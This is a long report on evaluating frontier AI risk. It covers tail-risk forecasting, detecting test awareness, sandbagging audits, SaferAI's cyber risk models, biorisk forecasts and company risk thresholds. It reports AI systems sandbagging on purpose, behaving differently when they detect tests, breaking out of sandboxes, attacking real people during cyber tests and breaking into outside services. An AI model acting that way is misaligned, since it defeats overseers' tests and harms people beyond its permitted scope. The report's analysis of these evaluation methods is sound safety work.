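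They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an improvement because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

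Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of instructions, each describing a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to go ahead with changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, they were off by 0.14. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

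The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and assumed that real requests are of the same kind as test requests. The agent that misbehaves only in real hospitals breaks this assumption. Its ten highest scores would all come from situations in which it behaved well, so the line through them would predict that it will keep behaving well.

### Detecting awareness of a test

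Evaluation awareness can bias a propensity test in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring this awareness, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

After Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-ran the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that mistakes real people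 for simulated ones is dangerous to them.

The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to read the reasoning that many models write before they act. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). That rate is very high, but a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. To interpret the figure, evaluators would also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility during real work. If that rate were also 96%, the model would not be telling tests apart from real work.

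Models can also detect that they are in a test without mentioning it, so researchers look at internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. In all six models it examined, the probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that, given one random prompt of each kind, the probe would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe may partly be detecting the style of test prompts, so its success doesn't prove that a model has concluded anything about its situation.

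For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined whether awareness of being tested affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signals link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

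More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are difficult to build. UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

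### Sandbagging and practice audits

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it. This is hard to detect because researchers don't know how well the model could have done. They therefore practise on models that have been deliberately given a hidden flaw, so that somebody knows what there is to find. AI researchers call these "model organisms", by analogy with the laboratory mice that biologists use to study disease.

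*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes such an exercise, led by AISI. A red team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged on some tests, scoring at least 10 percentage points lower than when the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers.

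In 160 person-hours, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. The transcripts were misleading because the sandbaggers answered as a weaker model would. Probes of internal activity did better, correctly detecting deception by one sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives.

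The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It showed each model a correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have gotten by calling every model a sandbagger.

The training worked better than the detection. Training on a single correct demonstration restored every sandbagger's full performance, although demonstrations from other kinds of task didn't work. Some honest models improved too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before they measure a dangerous ability, because they then don't need to know whether the model was holding back.

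This remedy works only for capability tests, because if evaluators train the hospital's agent on an example of good behaviour, they may change the tendency they were trying to measure.

The exercise had only one blue team, so it can't provide a detection rate for real audits. It may also have been unusually hard in one respect, because the red team trained the sandbagging directly into its models, leaving no written reasoning about it to find. But a model that developed the strategy by itself might resist the training that worked here. Anthropic has also made practice models, using Claude Sonnet 4, and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. It acknowledges that this result may not hold for much more capable models.

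### Does awareness make the tests worthless?

If a model can tell that it is being tested, a sceptic could argue that the test shows only how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic replies in the August report that this awareness only partially undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

The sandbox results show that the disagreement depends on how often Mythos 5.2 treats a scenario as a test. Mythos 5 broke out 39% of the time, and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying tendency to break out but never does so when it treats a scenario as a test. It would then have to treat 92% of scenarios as tests to reach 3.1%. If it treated 43% as tests, the rate would still be 22%, and something else, such as better training, would have to explain the rest of the fall.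 If it treated 96% as tests, the rate would be 1.6%, and awareness alone could explain the whole improvement.

The 43% figure is more relevant because it counts only cases in which awareness seems to have influenced a choice. But both figures come from other tests, and Anthropic's procedure may miss some cases. Better training probably explains much of the improvement, though the published numbers don't prove it. Anthropic and AISI have a similar dispute over whether training or awareness made newer models behave better than Mythos 5 in re-runs of AISI's July test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

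Evaluators could measure the effect more directly by finding the internal signal that corresponds to "this is a test", weakening it, and running the same scenarios again. As a control, they would weaken an unrelated signal by the same amount, in case the interference itself changes the model's behaviour. A rise in break-outs from 3% to 5% would mean that awareness had hidden a small and known part of the problem, while a rise to 40% would mean that the original result was worthless. This is essentially the information that cheema finds missing from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

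A measurement like this would still not resolve the hardest case, selective misalignment. Suppose that before testing, evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model is crudely misaligned and a 1% chance that it is selectively misaligned. A crudely misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing their tests, while a selectively misaligned model or a safe one is certain to pass. If the model passes, the probability of crude misalignment falls to about 0.5%, but the probability of selective misalignment rises slightly, to about 1.05%. The sceptic is therefore right about selective misalignment, but Anthropic's reply is reasonable for everything else.

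To reduce the remaining 1%, evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the model misbehaving during a test. Anthropic relies partly on testing whether its models could hide a tendency to misbehave. It finds them poor at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, and at acting selectively enough to avoid notice. Mowshowitz replies that these tests are also evaluations, so a model that was good at hiding things might hide that ability too. Training records and internal signals are less open to this objection, although researchers are still learning to interpret the signals.

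This evidence may also get weaker as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

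## Likelihood and severity: putting numbers on a scenario

Tests of capability, uplift and propensity each supply part of a risk estimate. To complete it, evaluators also need to know how often people would attempt the harm and how much damage each success would do. For one scenario, the simplest calculation is

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm per success

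Expected harm is an average over many imagined versions of the same year, so the harm in any actual year could be much higher or lower.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 ransomware gangs each attack five hospitals a year. To succeed, a gang has to get into the network, spread through it and lock the files before anyone stops the attack. A new AI model then lets each gang make eight attempts a year and improves its chances of spreading through a network. The calculation below uses invented figures.

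| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 × 5 = 100 | 20 × 8 = 160 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 24 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $48 million |

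The model has multiplied the expected harm by 2.4. The extra attempts alone would have added $12 million and the better spreading alone $10 million, but together they add $28 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Since the formula multiplies its terms, we can divide the increase fairly using logarithms. This assigns ln 1.6 ÷ ln 2.4, or 54%, to the attempts and ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.4, or 46%, to the spreading. The split is useful to a hospital, which can make spreading harder by dividing up its network but can do little about the number of attempts.

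### SaferAI's six steps

The non-profit SaferAI has built a much fuller version of this calculation. Murray and colleagues published the method in December 2025, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. It has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and method, and favoured combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. The nine range from amateurs altering invoices to a leading state's spies stealing missile designs.
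2. **Choose the parameters.** These are the terms of the formula above, with the attempts split into attackers and attempts per attacker, and a separate chance of success for each step. The steps come from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.
3. **Estimate a baseline.** The team estimated each parameter for attackers without useful AI, from sources such as police and security companies, and an expert reviewed the results.
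4. **Choose indicators.** These are test scores that carry some information about the parameters. Out of 24 tests, the team picked Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them.
5. **Map scores to parameters.** Experts estimate what each parameter would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
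6. **Simulate the total.** A computer combines the estimates, along with the experts' uncertainty about them.

One of the nine baselines covers ten gangs, each with about ten members, that attack small and medium-sized firms through flaws in their public websites and devices. The team estimated that each gang makes 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% succeed, and that a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

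10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, which range from 50% to 90%. About $650,000 of the damage is the cost of recovery. The other $165,000 is the ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

The team checked these figures against the gangs' income. The figures imply that a gang collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people in this trade would collect around $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million, so the estimate is at least plausible. However, a model with twice as many attacks and half the success rate would pass the same check. The check also doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage.

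### Asking experts for ranges

Nobody has data on how a BountyBench score changes a gang's chances, so experts have to estimate the effect. Group discussion alone is a poor way to get their estimates, because people tend to defer to whoever speaks first or most confidently. Structured elicitation tries to prevent this by having the experts make their estimates alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates alone. The final figures are combined mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree on a compromise.

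SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, the attacks on small firms, because even one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI capability. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion between the two rounds.

The discussion showed why the experts disagreed. Some doubted that AI would bring many new gangs into the business, because skill wasn't the main barrier. LockBit, which supplies ransomware to other criminals, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old, publicly available ransomware code instead of relying on a supplier. If two experts give different numbers for these reasons, somebody could investigate their disagreement.

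For each parameter, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The ranges matter because a best guess can be far from the average. In the hospital example, suppose the most likely damage is $2 million, but it could be anything from $0.5 million to $20 million. SaferAI uses a curve for such quantities whose average is

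(lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) ÷ 6

That gives $4.75 million per success and raises the expected harm without AI from $20 million to $47.5 million. Changing this one uncertain parameter moves the estimate by as much as adding AI did.

To combine the ranges, SaferAI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times to show how widely the product could vary. Drawing all the values in each repetition from the same expert preserves any tendency that person has to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the parameters.

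The experts were not always careful. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and these disagreements grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

### What the cyber models found

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. Harm rose further in the simulations when attackers had an AI that could solve every task in both tests. All of these results assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards, and they are a year older than the models that took over Zero Energy.

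Murray and colleagues divided each increase among the parameters with the logarithmic method used above. No single parameter contributed the most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never did in any of them. One reason they report is that more attempts would attract more police attention. A developer that measured only how much AI improves the chance of a successful break-in would therefore miss part of the risk, because AI can also bring in more attackers or increase the damage.

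Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, partly because the estimators assumed that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how the estimates were made. In the hospital example, the damage ranged from $0.5 million to $20 million. If an estimator kept the same best guess but narrowed the range to between $1 million and $3 million for attacks with AI, the average damage for those attacks would be $2 million. The expected harm would be $47.5 million without AI and $48 million with it, so a large real effect would almost disappear. Something similar happened in SaferAI's models, so the apparent falls are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

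### Language models as experts

The odd ranges came from a language model. Human experts are too scarce and expensive to estimate thousands of parameters, so SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. SaferAI used these answers as the AI estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, and one human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

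Both humans and simulated experts estimated the attacks on small firms, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so an estimator that gives half the human figure for each of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage will get an eighth of the total. The humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones, so the results for the other eight scenarios may well be too low.

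The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. For some parameters, they predicted less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for developing this approach further because language models have learned from threat reports and academic papers, people can inspect their stated reasoning, and they are cheap enough to use for many more assessments. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since the system estimating the risk is the same kind as the system being assessed. A model that underestimates what AI can do for criminals could repeat the mistake in every scenario, and a misaligned one could deliberately give low estimates. For now, simulated experts are most useful for finding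 the parameters that affect the total most, so that the few available human experts can concentrate on those.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline like the one for ransomware, so forecasters have to judge the probability more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, under various assumptions.

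| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% if the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, and about 14% if it stayed at 1.5%. The safeguards in the last row are protection against jailbreaks and a law that makes companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about 90% of the increase.

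Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the study implies that the median expert should have immediately raised the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. But the experts may have imagined this ability arriving along with other advances, when AI was far more useful in the laboratory. Active Site's trial that summer, which found no clear uplift for beginners in the laboratory, supports this reading. The test result was probably a weaker sign of danger than the experts had assumed.

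*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, links several other hypothetical abilities to a similar rise to 1.5%. This may mean the experts treated any impressive result as a general sign of dangerous AI, without working out what each ability would let an attacker do. Their comparison of risk with and without safeguards is more useful than any single percentage. But it describes safeguards that are in place, and Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months on some of its platforms.

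### The dispute over quantification

Critics of these methods worry about false precision. A figure of $102 million looks like a measurement, even though it comes from four rough estimates. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts for a workshop on risk modelling, and some doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data. Extra detail can make a model look more accurate while adding more guesses.

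Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the specific numbers. They argue that publishing numbers still helps because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. The methodology paper adds that vague claims are harder to prove wrong. For example, almost any outcome would fit a developer's claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, so that claim is harder to disprove than a prediction of a tenfold increase.

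The history of nuclear power gives this reply some support, because it shows how a model can be wrong about the total risk and still correctly identify where the danger lies. Critics attacked the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew part of its support for them. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the Commission's decision, began with minor faults.

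#### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities is simple only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of the gangs are skilled, with an 80% chance at each of three steps, and half are clumsy, with a 20% chance. Then 26% of attacks succeed. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 50%, gives only 12.5%, which is too low because most of the gangs that pass the first step are skilled. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mentions this concern as the "multi-stage fallacy". Splitting a claim into many steps can make the final estimate too low if forecasters don't adjust the probability of each later step for success at the earlier ones.

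SaferAI asks experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. In this example, the correct answers would be 50%, 68% and 76%, which multiply to 26%. The method is therefore sound in principle, but it relies on experts to account for the earlier steps in their heads. The other parameters can also affect one another. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more gangs will attempt them, and hospitals will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out the defenders' response, partly because attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Adding every connection would be hard, since ten parameters have 45 possible pairs.

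A simpler approach is to describe a new AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. They could consider profits, defences and anything else they thought important. But each expert might imagine a different scenario, and nobody could tell which parameter was responsible for a high estimate. Evaluators could use both methods and investigate any large gap between the results.

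#### Rare disasters

A few extreme cases can dominate the average, as the supplier attack did in the first ransomware table. In the hospital example without AI, suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spreads through a software supplier and costs $5 billion instead of $2 million. The average harm per successful attack rises to about $7 million, and the expected annual harm rises from $20 million to about $70 million.

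Murray and colleagues accept that people are bad at including such cases when estimating an average, and suggest modelling them separately. Their published ranges are also easy to misread. With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts put the expected annual harm from the attacks on small firms between $9 million and $1.7 billion (a 90% range). This range describes uncertainty about the average annual harm. It doesn't mean that there is a 5% chance of more than $1.7 billion in damage next year, though an insurer or a government would want that kind of figure.

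#### Two tests and many kinds of attack

The link between the tests and real attacks is weak in places. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files. Several of the human experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from these puzzles. Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, although phishing showed the largest increase.

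SaferAI also needed a shortcut to turn a score into a level of capability. It ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty and assumed that a model able to solve one task could solve all the easier ones. But the best system for which it had results, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added up these ranks and treated the system as if it had solved tasks 1 to 14, whose ranks have nearly the same sum. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it leaves out the skill needed for task 41, which the system could have given an attacker.

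The modellers reply that an uplift trial, the more direct alternative, can measure only existing systems, and that nobody can run one with a leading state's spies. Test scores let them estimate the effect of future systems. Their results also give some guidance on which tests to improve. The experts' estimates rose faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, possibly because BountyBench is more realistic.

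#### Little to check against

Risk modellers can test a flood model against decades of flood records, but records of ransomware attacks are incomplete because gangs don't publish their failures and many victims hide attacks. As more criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to find out how successful they would have been without it. For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no outcomes to compare with the forecast.

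Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. An uplift trial could test the estimated chance of success at one step. Modellers can also vary each parameter to see whether the conclusion changes, and build several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all show that offline backups would prevent more of it than staff training, a hospital has a good reason to buy the backups. Matching results are weaker evidence when the models rely on the same data or experts, as they often will in such a small field.

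### Where the numbers are usable

Numbers are already useful for comparing risks and defences in common cybercrime, which has the best data. Comparisons are more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. If the harm per success in the hospital example were $20 million instead of $2 million, both totals would be ten times too low, but AI would still multiply the harm by 2.4. The dollar totals are only rough orders of magnitude. The nine scenarios cover only some kinds of attack, so their sum would be closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all the harm AI could do through cybercrime.

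The method works less well for attacks that nobody carries out today. If no amateurs currently attack uranium plants, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Modellers then have to guess how many amateurs would try once AI made such attacks possible, and the final figure depends almost entirely on that guess.

Estimating the risk of biological attacks in numbers can help people compare safeguards and state how worried they are, but the historical record can't show whose estimate is right. Even if the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 1.5%, the chance of 50 years without one would be 47%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore do little to show whether the annual risk is 1.5% or 0.3%.

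Numerical estimates are least usable for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to this risk, but past cases reveal little about it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how often agents leave their test environments, but almost none of how often a small escape would grow into a catastrophe. Evaluators can still measure some of the steps, such as how often a monitor catches a known kind of sabotage. But a probability for the whole scenario would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever estimated the remaining steps.

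## Thresholds: deciding how much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether to release a model requires both an estimate of its risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The limit should preferably be set before the evaluation results arrive, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find any result acceptable. A threshold records this limit and the action required if the risk exceeds it.

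### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise to add filters against cyber misuse once a model can take over a weakly defended network without help. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example to no more than 20 extra successful attacks on hospitals a year.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Capabilities are much easier to measure than risk, but a capability threshold on its own is somewhat arbitrary. If a company never states how much harm it would accept, nobody can check whether it should have set the threshold at breaking into a weakly defended network or a well-defended one. They want companies to define a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would exceed it and which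 safeguards would bring the risk back down, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

To see how this could work in the hospital example, suppose that 1,000 amateurs attempt an attack, 10% succeed without the model, and the limit is 20 extra attacks a year. Under the earlier formula for extra attacks, N × g × (u − b), the highest acceptable success rate with the model, u, depends on g, the share who get past the safeguards.

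| Share who get past the safeguards | Highest acceptable success rate with the model |
|---|---|
| 100% (no safeguards) | 12% |
| 16% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 50% |

A developer that expected its filters to stop 95% of the amateurs could set two capability thresholds. At a success rate of 12%, it would have to switch the filters on, and at 50% it would need better ones. But if a published jailbreak let 16% of the amateurs through, a model at the 50% threshold would cause 64 extra attacks, over three times the limit. Because of errors like this, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

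They also worry that a strict limit would reward low estimates. A company that needs an answer below 20 can probably find one, since outsiders can't easily show that g is 16% and not 5%. But without a limit, the company could call any estimate acceptable and wouldn't even need to adjust it, whereas a stated limit at least makes the disagreement about facts.

### What aviation's limit leaves out

Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, is a risk threshold. At that limit, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK's nuclear regulator uses two thresholds for a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public. It considers the risk unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

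AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour as a unit for setting risk limits. For a service with a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A limit per year makes more sense. The limit also has to cover harms of very different sizes, whereas an aircraft failure mostly endangers the people on one aircraft.

One solution is to set several limits, each for a different amount of damage. In the first ransomware table, the annual chance of at least $20 million in damage was 5.2%, and the chance of at least $5 billion was 0.2%. If the limits were 10% and 0.1%, the model would pass the first and fail the second, a difference that a single limit on average harm would hide.

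Aviation regulators also set their limit for the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to do this for AI, because it requires weighing the harm against the technology's benefits and the cost of safeguards. A company that makes this judgment itself profits from the benefits, while other people bear much of the harm.

### The thresholds at three companies

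The table summarises the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026. For the two other frameworks, it relies on the descriptions in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

| Company | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, vetting of exempt users, jailbreak bounties and security controls |
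| | A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Similar protections for more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| | A model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Published accounts of its abilities, propensities and monitoring |
| | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |
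| OpenAI | "High": a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| | "Critical": a model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat | Safeguards during development, even if no release is planned |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Stronger security and safeguards, with conditions for halting release or development |

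Nearly all of these are capability thresholds. One of Google's levels for weapons comes closer to a risk threshold because it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but the definition gives no figure for "severe".

The companies also cover different dangers. OpenAI applies its two levels to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Google also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, so the ability to take over well-defended networks would not by itself put a model over any of the four thresholds.

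### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. Before the release, it acknowledged that the model might be at that level. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting until December, when AISI's Zero Energy tests provided strong evidence but customers were already using the model.

The rating didn't prevent the release, because OpenAI's framework lets the company release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The extra requirement at this level applies during development, while staff are still training and testing the model. This is sensible, because a dangerous model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

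Once a model has reached the highest level, a stronger successor can't trigger anything new. The EU's Code of Practice tries to prevent this by requiring developers to define, for each risk, at least one level that their model has not reached.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can compare a threshold with either absolute risk (the risk the world would face if every developer acted the same way) or marginal risk (the risk this developer adds).

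In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

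Suppose five firms offer equally capable models, and each of the 1,000 amateurs has an independent 50% chance of getting past any one firm's safeguards. About 969 will get help from at least one model. If 30% of those who get help succeed, compared with 10% of the rest, the five firms together cause about 194 extra successful attacks a year. If one firm withdrew its model, about 938 amateurs would still get help, and extra attacks would fall by only about six.

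If the limit were ten extra attacks per firm, all five firms would fail an absolute test but pass a marginal one, even though the total was 194. The five marginal contributions add up to only 31, so the marginal test does not attribute most of the harm to any firm.

The order of release also matters. The first firm to release would add 100 attacks and clearly fail the marginal test. The second would add 50, the third 25, the fourth about 12 and the fifth six. If the first four firms release despite exceeding the limit, the fifth can meet it without taking any precautions.

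Anthropic is right that one firm can achieve little here by acting alone. If a single firm improved its safeguards so that they let only about 2% of the amateurs through, the total would fall from 194 attacks to 188. Bringing it down to 20 would require all five firms to do the same. But each firm could use this argument, and if they all do, nothing changes. The argument is a good one for rules that bind all five firms, but it does little to show that the outcome is acceptable.

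Anthropic's policy includes some protections against misusing the marginal risk argument. If the industry's absolute risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building highly capable models. These conditions make the company's reasoning visible but don't limit the total risk.

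Developers can also fix the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's "High" level for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, a model can't pass just because the developer's competitors have already released something dangerous.

### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

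Anthropic changed two of its thresholds in 2026. The first, for automated AI research, is meant to give early warning that progress may become too fast to control. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its revision log that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the old threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy set the new threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

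Readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But the two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

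Improving algorithms requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers must work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast. If they worked only twice as fast, overall progress in Anthropic's example would speed up by about 20%. Anyone who had understood the threshold as doubled productivity would have expected the warning much earlier.

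In May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A version from 2025 counted several kinds of help to state weapons programmes, including substantially accelerating existing work. The current version depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic says this better matches the threat it is concerned about. Mowshowitz accepts that this is the main scenario but worries about considering no others. For instance, a model that helped an existing team of experts finish in half the time might not cross the new threshold, because the team already had the expertise.

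### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x and more likely too high than too low, but the company added that exceeding 2x overall "seems plausible".

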